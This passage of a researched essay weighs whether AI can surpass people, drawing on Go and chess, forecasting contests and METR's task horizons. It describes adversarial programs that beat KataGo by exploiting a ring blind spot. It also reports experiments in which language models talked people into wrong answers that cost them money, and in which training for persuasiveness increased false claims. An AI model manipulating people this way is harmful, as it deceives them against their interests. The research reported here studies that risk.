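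By 2025 Deutsch was using large language models and told Sana that they let him write perhaps twice as fast. That December he said in The Spectator's *David Deutsch* (2025) that AGI was nowhere near and that existing language models were not the way to achieve it. TCS's *Technology, Computation and Superintelligence*, a discussion programme's website, lists a session with him on 30 July 2026 about the limitations of the language-model approach.

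SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* reports that Deutsch spoke with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on 24 September 2025. Altman imagined a future model, GPT-8, that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had chosen the problem and how it had solved it. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that this would convince Deutsch that the model had general intelligence. He thinks general intelligence consists mainly in choosing what to aim for.

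Albergotti (2026) reports in *Demis Hassabis on the link between AI for art and AI for science* that Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, uses a similar test, which is whether an AI with only the evidence Einstein had could discover relativity. Albergotti thinks today's models probably could not. Passing either test would be strong evidence of creativity, but failing would prove little, because almost every human would fail too. Deutsch finds creativity in much humbler work, such as gardening. He told Sana that a gardener decides what the garden should be while working on it.

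### A gap in practice

Deutsch's view rules out a difference in kind between people and machines but allows an enormous difference in practice. He accepts that a mathematician who thinks ten times as fast will think ten times as much, although an astronomer who needs three years of satellite data will still have to wait three years. He sees less value in copying minds. When an interviewer proposed a billion copies of Deutsch, he replied that they would all compete for the same job, since people are valuable for their differences. But the copies could work on different problems from the first day and would soon know different things.

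In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, the sociologist Collins doubts that AI can make genuine scientific discoveries without belonging to a community of scientists. But he accepts that computers working with clean data or fixed rules can find things that people cannot, because people lack the speed and endurance. If a machine found a theory this way that would take 32 million years to check by hand, people would have to trust other machines to check it, even if Deutsch is right about what people can understand in principle.

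How far people could follow a superhuman machine may depend on the subject. *Davidmanheim's Shortform* (2025) observes that people can mostly follow superhuman chess because the machine is still playing chess. In a field without fixed rules, a superhuman researcher might introduce one new concept after another, and people would have to learn each one before they could follow the next.

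## Chess and Go, where machines passed people, 1997 to 2026

Chess and Go show what can happen to human experts after machines surpass them. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. Both games leave exact records, so researchers can check whether people improved afterwards and how far they remain behind machines.

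### How the machines won

Deep Blue won mainly by speed. It examined about 200 million positions a second and scored them with its programmers' formulas, which were based largely on the pieces each side still had. This approach failed in Go, where players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid to surround territory. SMARTmania's *Před ChatGPT byl AlphaGo* gives an average of about 35 possible moves per turn in chess and 250 in Go. Looking four moves ahead therefore means checking about 1.5 million sequences in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. Go stones also all have the same value, so programs could not tell who was winning just by counting them.

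In 2006 the computer scientist Rémi Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search, in which a program plays many quick random games from a position and favours the moves that win most often. Go programs using it could beat top professionals, but only with a head start of four stones.

DeepMind added two neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples. It trained one on 30 million positions from strong players' games to predict the move a person would make. AlphaGo then played millions of games against itself, and DeepMind used these to train the other network to predict the winner from any position. With the networks guiding its search, AlphaGo examined about a thousandth as many positions as Deep Blue had.

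AlphaGo beat Lee by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) reports that the engineers put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. A program that only imitated people would almost never have chosen it. AlphaGo chose it because its search showed that the move was likely to win. Lee won the fourth game with a move that AlphaGo had rated just as improbable for a human.

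In 2017 DeepMind stopped using human games to train its Go program. AlphaGo Zero began with only the rules and random moves, and after three days of playing itself it beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. AlphaZero then used the same method to master chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go.

Self-play removes the limit set by human examples because the program learns from its own searches, which improve as it trains. Suppose the network gives a good move a probability of only 1 per cent, but the search finds that the move tends to win and chooses it. Training then raises the network's probability for that move, so the next search starts from a better guess and gets further. The rules of the game determine who won, so training doesn't need a human strong enough to judge the program's moves.

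AlphaZero's chess is still partly familiar to people. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that they could read many human chess concepts from its network, although it had trained without any human games. This supports the idea that any mind with limited resources will invent concepts, and that some will match ours.

### What professional Go players learned

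Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. Griffiths was one of the researchers. They used KataGo, a superhuman Go program that anyone can download, to judge the first 60 moves of each game. For every move, KataGo chose its own best alternative and estimated how often each of the two would lead to a win. The decision quality of the human move is then

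100 − (win rate of KataGo's move − win rate of the human move).

If KataGo's move would win 54 per cent of the time and the professional's 51 per cent, the professional scores 97.

The quality of players' decisions barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Familiar moves improved by an average of about 0.6 percentage points in the chance of winning. A player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so she avoids losing roughly 18 percentage points in total.

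Professional players also departed from known sequences earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that created a sequence not seen before in their records. Before 2016, these novel moves scored about 0.61 points worse than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, the gap shrank to about 0.09 points.

Several tests suggest that players did more than memorise the machines' moves. About 60 per cent of the human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too. So did moves after the 20th, by which point 99 per cent of games had reached a sequence new to the records. Players also responded better when an opponent departed from the program's recommendations, which made memorised sequences useless. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) suggests that players seem to benefit from seeing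 a program's reasoning, such as the continuations it considered, but may gain little from seeing its moves alone.

The study used KataGo to score moves by players who had learned from similar programs, so some of the rise could reflect players copying the programs' style. But such programs beat every professional, so their style is a good guide to winning. The study also had no comparison group of professionals without access to AI. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement, but AI seems the most likely cause of the rise after 66 years of little change.

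AI's effect on the variety of play is less clear. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) reviews evidence from four centuries of Go and describes AI's disruption of opening play as modest and short-lived. The variety of openings peaked in the early 1980s and was already falling before AlphaGo. In chess, 60 per cent of the experts surveyed for *Mixture of Masters* (2026) thought heavy reliance on AI had made players' styles more alike. Go has also changed beyond the opening. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) finds that professionals now sustain positions in which different parts of the board depend more strongly on one another, closer to those in the programs' own games.

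During the long flat period, thousands of talented people studied Go full-time and still missed good moves that they could use once a machine had shown them. This is what Chomsky's milder kind of limit would look like, where ideas are within human reach but people don't find them because they try too many others first.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knew

Go professionals worked out for themselves what to learn from the programs. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues instead searched inside AlphaZero for chess ideas that people did not have, then tried to teach those ideas to people (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

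AlphaZero's network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction among these numbers, which they wrote as another list, v. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives v·z, a score for how strongly the concept is present. They then proceeded in four steps:

1. They collected positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. These were likely to involve advanced ideas.
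2. In each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with lines it had rejected. They looked for the simplest v that scored the preferred line at least as high at every step, or at least as low if the plan was to avoid something.
3. They tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions of that type. The student trained on some examples and then faced new ones. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
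4. They checked whether they could reconstruct v more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. If not, they discarded it as probably familiar. This removed another 27.1 per cent of those left.

Of every thousand candidates, about 17 survived. Many of the others were ideas people already had or applied to only one position.

The 2023 preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* describes a study of four grandmasters: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

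| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 to 47 per cent. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to a square where a pawn can chase it away, then retreats it to the square the grandmaster would have chosen in the first place. This apparent waste of time lures the pawn forward and weakens the black king's defence. White can then sacrifice the queen, the most valuable piece, and still have the better position, whereas the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

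Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and its results support no stronger claim. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of chance variation) of 0.12. But the spread of gains and losses implies a standard error of at least 0.3, so the average gain is less certain than the paper suggests. No control group practised without AlphaZero's solutions, and the players may simply have learned to look for strange moves.

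The study still gives some evidence that a machine can develop useful concepts that experts lack but can learn. It cannot show that people could learn everything AlphaZero learned, because the researchers kept only concepts that another network had learned from examples. The researchers also struggled to put these concepts into words, so the grandmasters seem to have picked up part of a skill that neither group could fully describe.

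### The gap that remained

After a decade of study, people still could not match the machines. In July 2026 the world's top Go player, Shin Jin-seo, played three games against KataGo with a head start of two stones, worth about 18 points. He had asked for the handicap because, he said, "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game" (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*). He lost the first game after an unusual early move made his month of preparation useless.

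He won the other two. In the second, he followed an opening pattern from the AI era for more than 50 moves without a mistake, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. The professional Park Jung-sang, quoted in The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), thought that even three stones would have been difficult without ten years of learning from AI. Before AlphaGo, machines needed a four-stone handicap against the best professionals.

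Three games are too few to show how large the gap is, and Shin Jin-seo was not confident that he could win regularly with two stones. Some analysts had expected a person to need six stones. People have improved since 2016, but so have the programs, which have also become much easier to make. In March 2026, ZDNet Korea's *AI에게 지고 웃은 이세돌, '먼저 온 미래'를 껴안다* reported that Lee, who is not a programmer, had used an AI agent to build a Go program in 30 minutes and then lost to it.

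### How a superhuman program can lose to a bad player

People can beat KataGo without a handicap by playing in ways that would not normally count as good Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to defeat KataGo, using about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo itself. The second program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo running at a superhuman setting, but lost to human amateurs.

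The attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent until shortly before it loses the ring, often until the last move. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong Go player, learned the trick from the attacker's games. Without a computer's help, he beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90 per cent of their games. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

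KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to the program's training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a new attacker that still won 56 per cent of games against a version from May 2024, even when that version searched very deeply. They also put one program through nine rounds of attack and defence, and built another with a different type of network. New attackers beat both, mostly with variations on the ring.

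Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes this weakness. A program that practises only against itself meets an opponent with the same blind spot, so neither side learns to punish the mistake. Amateurs easily learn to recognise the danger, and people can explain to a novice how to avoid it. Self-play can therefore take a program far beyond human level in the positions it usually meets but leave it below amateur level in others. Today's general-purpose models are also uneven in this way. People had used KataGo for years before another program revealed the weakness.

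### Teams of people and machines

After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which each player could consult a computer, in the hope that the machine would calculate while the person planned. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) describes "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008 in which such teams, known as centaurs, did better than the best people and the best programs alone. Kasparov concluded that a weak player who worked well with a machine could beat a strong computer, and even a strong player who used a machine badly. *Effective Generative AI* (2024) quotes this conclusion to support similar partnerships in medicine and business.

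The teams' advantage depended on people covering the machines' weaknesses. As chess programs improved, people's skill at chess became a poorer guide to their team's results. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) finds that people's contribution shifted to choosing, configuring and tuning the programs. In correspondence chess, where players may consult programs for days, nearly all top-level games now end in draws, so a human partner has little chance to make a difference.

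Machines may also take over deciding when to trust which partner. "Modeling the Centaur" paired a strong chess program with one trained to play like a human, and found that the right mixture could beat either alone. A network that had learned to choose between them, with no chess expertise built in, chose better than a human expert did. A weaker partner can therefore still contribute if someone or something can tell when its advice is better.

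### How far games can stand for science and politics

As Dean points out, Go has fixed, fully known rules and a single reward at the end, for winning. A program can therefore easily play millions of games and tell whether it won each one. Mathematics comes closest to this, because a computer can check a formal proof as reliably as it can score a game. The record of chess and Go is a fair guide to what machines can do where it is easy to practise and to check success.

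In most of science, unlike in chess and Go, researchers don't know all the rules, so a program that practised in a simulation would learn the simulation's mistakes too. Experiments can also take years and give ambiguous results. Machines may still surpass scientists, but not through self-play alone. The games are also a doubtful guide to how people would fare afterwards. Chess and Go survived because spectators want to watch people compete, but a patient who needs a drug doesn't mind whether a person discovered it.

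Politics is even less like a board game. Citizens disagree about what counts as winning, and a government can't replay a decade to see whether another policy would have worked better. A machine could become far better than any minister at predicting the effects of a tax, but people would still have to decide which outcome they wanted.

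## The objection that machines have ceilings too, and its tests up to 2026

Programs surpassed people at chess and Go, where the rules are fixed and practice games are easy to generate. Critics argue that machines may reach a ceiling elsewhere, for reasons that involve logic, chaos, physics, the nature of intelligence or the time that experiments take. They also argue that skilled people may already be close to the best possible performance at some tasks. Machines have limits, but a limit stops them from surpassing people only if it lies near human ability. The speed of light, for example, does not stop aeroplanes from travelling faster than horses.

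### Intelligence without a single scale

The technology writer Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept because intelligence consists of many different abilities. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is worse than people at most other kinds of thinking. Kelly expects engineers to create hundreds of new kinds of mind, each better than people at some things but none better at everything. He thinks every design involves trade-offs, so a general-purpose mind can't match specialised ones at their own tasks.

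Kelly is right that no single number ranks all minds, but people can still compare minds one task at a time. If a machine did better than every person at every task on a long list, it would be reasonable to call it smarter.

His claim about trade-offs has held up less well. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the systems that win forecasting contests run on the same large language models as most other AI products. Understanding AI, a newsletter, reports that in November 2026 a mathematician working with one such model, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. But these models are still much better at some things than at others, which fits Kelly's picture better than it fits the idea of a ladder of intelligence.

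Kelly also asks why human intelligence couldn't be the maximum, since every physical quantity he can think of is finite. But a finite limit can still be far above the human level. The size of the skull, the body's energy supply and the speed of nerve fibres all limit the brain, and none of these applies to a data centre. Kelly accepts that he could be wrong and that the chance of a superhuman AI is greater than zero.

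The AI researcher François Chollet argued in a November 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is implausible. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes Chollet's own summary, in which he describes a brain as one part of a system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. Children who grow up without human company don't develop normal human intelligence, and a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. Chollet thinks that our surroundings limit our intelligence more than our brains do, so a better brain alone would achieve little.

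He supported this with the "no free lunch" theorem, which concerns averages over all conceivable problems. Suppose someone sees the first two digits of a three-digit string of 0s and 1s and has to predict the third. Only two strings start with those digits, one ending in 0 and the other in 1. If every string is equally likely, no method of prediction can do better than guessing.

In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky answers that the real world is full of patterns, so some methods work much better in it than others. He compares several ways to predict a coin that may be biased. One method always gives heads a 73 per cent chance, which is ideal for one particular coin and bad for most others. Another, Laplace's rule, learns from experience. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next flip a chance of

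(M + 1)/(M + N + 2)

of being heads. After four heads and no tails, for example, the chance is 5/6. Within a few hundred flips, this rule does almost as well as the fixed method on the coin that suits the fixed method, and it also copes with a coin that lands heads 7 per cent of the time. A person is more general still, because she would notice that a coin kept repeating heads, tails, tails, while Laplace's rule would only learn that a third of the flips were heads. Yudkowsky sees no reason why this ordering should stop with people.

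This is a good reply to the theorem, but Chollet's point about surroundings doesn't depend on the theorem. In the interview *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet accepts that systems can improve themselves but argues that the result is usually not explosive, because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck.

The best test so far is METR's review of internal data from the AI company Anthropic, described in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months,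 but had little confidence in this conclusion.

Before the report came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Bottlenecks have not prevented AI research from speeding up, but one doubling of the pace doesn't show whether each round of improvement will make the next one larger, as an intelligence explosion requires.

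### Gödel's theorem and the human mathematician

Some philosophers have used logic to argue that machines can never equal people. In 1959 the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas presented one such argument, based on Gödel's theorem. For any consistent formal system F that is rich enough for arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a statement G that in effect means "F cannot prove this statement". If F proved G, it would have proved something false. So if F is reliable, G is true and F cannot prove it. Lucas argued that a machine following the rules of F could never prove G, while a human mathematician can see that G is true. He concluded that no machine can fully represent a human mind.

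Hilary Putnam objected in 1960 that the mathematician knows only that if F is consistent, then G is true. F can prove this too, so she has no advantage unless she can tell that F is consistent. She may be able to do this for a simple system, but not for a program complicated enough to reason as a person does. People also hold inconsistent beliefs without noticing, so they cannot assume that a program modelled on them would be consistent.

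Another philosopher, C. H. Whiteley, pointed out in 1962 that Lucas faces a similar problem with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas can't say so without contradicting himself. Turing had already observed in 1950 that a person who outdoes one machine in this way has not outdone all machines at once. For instance, someone could add G to the machine's axioms. The improved machine would have its own unprovable statement, but it could prove everything the old one could and more.

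People have also done much less than Turing's halting theorem allows. One example is the "busy beaver" problem. It considers very simple computers with n internal states that start with a blank memory and eventually stop, and asks how many steps the longest-running one takes. For n from 1 to 4, the answers are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 2024 an online group of volunteers proved that the answer for n = 5 is 47,176,870.

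Anyone who knows the answer for n can tell whether a computer with n states will stop when started this way, by running it for that many steps. If it is still running after that, it will never stop. No program can work out the answer for every n, because that would solve a problem Turing proved unsolvable. But a machine that worked out the answer for more values of n than people can would still have surpassed them, even though it could never work out all of them.

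Logic sets the same ceilings for people and machines, so those ceilings give no reason to expect machines to stop at the human level.

### Problems whose cost explodes

A computer could solve some problems in principle, but only after far too many steps. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through n cities has (n − 1)!/2 routes to choose from, where (n − 1)! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n − 1. A machine that checked 10¹⁵ routes a second would take about a minute for 20 cities, ten years for 25 and 140 million years for 30.

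Speed helps little with problems in which each extra item doubles the number of steps. A person who does one step a second completes about 2²⁵ steps in a year, enough to solve a problem with 25 items. A chip that does 10¹⁵ steps a second completes about 2⁷⁵ in the same time, enough for 75 items. The chip is a million billion times faster, but the largest problem it can solve is only three times as large.

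Better methods can help much more than faster machines. In 1962 mathematicians published a way to solve the salesman's problem for n cities in roughly n² × 2ⁿ steps, by storing the best route through each group of cities and reusing it. For 30 cities this takes about 10¹² steps, so the machine that needed 140 million years would finish in a thousandth of a second. Real problems also have patterns that make them easier than the worst case. In 2006 David Applegate and colleagues found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no route was shorter.

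People discovered these methods, and a machine better at mathematics might find others. Nobody has proved that the travelling salesman problem has no fast general solution. If it has none, no mind will be able to solve some large problems, but people already cannot solve those.

### Chaos and the weather

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose a forecaster's first measurements contain an error e, this error doubles every D days, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches E. The forecast then lasts D × log₂(E/e) days. If the forecaster makes her measurements a thousand times more accurate, she gains D × log₂(1,000) days, or about ten doubling times. If the error doubles every day and a half, she gains about 15 days. She would need measurements a million times more accurate than the first ones to gain 30.

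The weather is even harder to predict than this formula suggests. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow much faster than errors in large storms. Measuring finer details therefore brings smaller and smaller gains. If the first improvement adds eight days to a forecast and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain can never exceed 16 days. Hindustan Times reports that weather forecasts become random about 15 days ahead.

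This ceiling looks real, and no amount of intelligence would remove it. But it is far above what people can do without computers, since nobody can work out next week's weather in their head. Limits on prediction also don't limit action to the same degree. A pilot can't predict every gust an hour ahead, but she can correct her course as each one arrives, and a machine that measures and reacts faster could fly more steadily.

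### Experiments, energy and matter

Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. He argues that nobody could find out how cells age by reading everything written about them, because the literature doesn't contain the data. Scientists have to run experiments on living cells, and they can't make the cells grow faster. He adds that physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Simulations can help, but they run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out, so researchers have to check them against reality.

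Kelly is right that experiments limit the pace of science, but intelligence affects how many experiments scientists need. Suppose one of 1,000 theories is true. A researcher who tests them one at a time needs about 500 experiments on average. If she can design each experiment to rule out half of the remaining theories, she needs ten. If she has enough equipment to test all the theories at once, she finishes in one round. Real experiments seldom divide the possibilities so neatly, but a better scientist can still save years by choosing better tests.

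AI has already replaced some laboratory work. Finding a protein's shape by experiment can take months or years. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted many shapes about as accurately as experiments could, and by 2022 DeepMind had released predictions for about 200 million proteins. But AlphaFold learned from a public collection of protein structures that laboratories had been building since 1971. AlphaFold shows that a machine can get much more out of existing experiments, though it may depend heavily on them.

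More recent systems also design experiments. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that the language model GPT-5 had planned experiments for a robotic laboratory. Over six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making proteins outside living cells, and the best one cut the cost by 40 per cent. The robots could test thousands of mixtures at once, but GPT-5 still had to wait for the results of one round before planning the next.

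Medicine is slower because the experiments involve patients. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a biological target for a lung disease and design a drug that acts on it. In a trial published in 2025, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by about 98 millilitres among those on the highest dose and fell by about 20 among those on the placebo. A perfect designer might have found a better drug sooner, but would still have needed 12 weeks to see these effects. Doctors also need larger and longer trials before they can rely on the drug.

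The need to wait for experiments therefore seems to limit how fast machines can make discoveries, particularly in biology and medicine, but not what they can eventually discover. Human scientists have to wait for the same results.

Physics also limits computation. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, even if a computer could use all its mass as energy. That is more than 10³⁴ times the rate of a human brain, crudely estimated at 10¹⁶ operations a second. No engineer could come anywhere near Lloyd's figure, but it suggests that the physical ceiling is far above us.

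Energy is a more practical constraint. A modern AI chip draws roughly 1,000 watts to perform about 10¹⁵ simple operations a second. By the same crude estimate, a brain running on 20 watts performs about 500 times as many operations per unit of energy. But a data centre can draw a billion watts, enough to run about a million chips, which together perform as many operations as 100,000 brains. A larger power supply can therefore make up for poor efficiency, as long as someone is willing to pay for it.

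### Forecasting near the limit of what anyone can know

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave a different reason to expect a ceiling in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They think people are so limited at chess that a machine could far surpass them, but that few real-world tasks are like this. In many tasks, chance causes unavoidable errors, and skilled people may already make few others. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

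A common way to score forecasts shows how this could happen. The forecaster gives an event a probability p, and her penalty is (1 − p)² if it happens and p² if it doesn't. Suppose an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, and nobody could know more than that. A perfect forecaster says 70 per cent, and her average penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. A weaker forecaster who says 60 per cent averages 0.22. Nearly all her penalty comes from chance, so even a perfect forecast would improve her score only slightly.

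This prediction had its first serious test in 2026. On 5 September, according to Hindustan Times, AI systems finished first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants. No AI had won it before. Entrants predicted things like the price of oil and whether any American state or EU country would restrict data centre construction. One man in Texas developed the winning system in less than 150 hours, for a couple of thousand dollars.

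The human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world. A separate comparison pitted ten professional forecasters, working as a team, against a team of the ten best AI systems. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores since 2024, where zero means that the teams did equally well and a negative score means that the professionals did better:

| Tournament | AI team's score against the professionals |
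|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result was a statistical tie. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 94 per cent of the time. When Wilson ranked everyone separately, the best individuals were still human. Professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring.

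The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July 2026. On the institute's test, several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, who are people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. One system ranked above them on questions from prediction markets, which often concern unusual events and depend more on judgement. But the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions.

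Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this. Its paper *Not So Fast* reports that AI has not equalled superforecasters in the company's work for clients, though it admits that the sample is small. It also says that Metaculus's professionals lead AI "by a large margin" in every tournament, but this doesn't fit the scores for 2026. Its better objection is that Metaculus asks only short-term questions. It may take years to learn whether machines are any good at long-term prediction.

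Conditional forecasts also remain difficult for AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes these forecasts, such as how the chance of a stock-market crash would change if the Democrats won an election. Governments would find them especially useful because they concern the effects of a decision. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on them about a year earlier, it did much worse than on ordinary questions. The researchers expect gradual improvement but think AI is still worse than the best people at these forecasts.

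Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has survived so far, because AI has caught up with teams of skilled people but has not clearly passed them. We would expect a tie if both had reached the limit of what anyone can know, but also if fast-improving AI had only just drawn level. If AI's lead over professionals stays near zero for several years while the models get better at other things, a ceiling will be the likelier explanation.

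Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) gives some reason to expect further gains. Its author, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, doubted a year earlier that language models could compete. He now thinks people often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take them too long, while an AI can do a week of his research in half an hour. He also lists faults that developers could probably fix, such as failing to read some web pages.

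Machines can already produce forecasts faster and more cheaply than people. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one company's AI produces a forecast in about ten minutes for a few dollars. Even if accuracy can't improve much further, a government could now afford forecasts about thousands of decisions that no team of people would have time to consider.

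### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests, but the evidence here is less favourable to them. In 2025 Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues paid people to take an online quiz, with more money for correct answers. Either a person or the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to talk them into a particular answer, and the human persuaders also earned more if they succeeded. The model succeeded more often than the human persuaders, whether it argued for the right answer or for a wrong one that meant the quiz-taker earned less.

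In the same year, Francesco Salvi and colleagues studied debates among 900 people. When GPT-4 knew basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political views, it was the more persuasive debater in 64 per cent of the debates that didn't end in a tie. Without this information, it did about as well as a human debater.

These experiments show that AI can persuade better than ordinary people in short online conversations, even at some cost to the person it persuades. The amounts of money were small, and the experiments don't show that AI would beat an experienced salesman or a fraudster who has months to win someone's trust. In a much larger study, also from 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that extra training could make a model up to 51 per cent more persuasive about politics, although the more persuasive models also made more false claims. This suggests that the models in the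 smaller experiments had not reached a ceiling.

### How long a task machines can finish

METR's best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has an AI model attempt each task six times and fits a curve to the results. A simple version of the curve is

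chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If h is eight hours and b is 1, the model has an 80 per cent chance of finishing a two-hour task.

The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can do, not how long it can work. When models succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. Success varies a lot between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

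The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By May 2026, METR warned that its tests could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's original chart showed the horizon doubling every four months, or growing eightfold in a year, and that the update found some abilities still improving exponentially. Kelly wrote in 2017 that he could find no evidence of exponential growth in what AI can do, but these measurements now provide some.

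Very long horizons are hard to measure because few people will spend days on a test. In January, METR (2026) had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and relied on estimates for the rest. The tasks are also tidier than most work. They come with clear instructions, a computer can usually score them, and they require no knowledge of earlier conversations or a company's own software.

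TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI's systems completed 46 per cent of the company's own two- to four-hour research tasks without help, up from 23 per cent in March. For four- to eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Naam calculates that the systems reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from METR's tests, he would have expected tasks more than 30 times as long.

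These figures are consistent. At OpenAI, the odds of success are a little over a third lower on four-to-eight-hour tasks than on two-to-four-hour tasks. If the odds change at the same rate for shorter tasks, the success rate rises from 46 per cent to 80 per cent at about 16 minutes, which is Naam's figure. Success therefore falls slowly as tasks get longer, but the systems also fail at many short ones. Task length is probably not the main difficulty. Real work often depends on background knowledge and judgement that METR's tests leave out.

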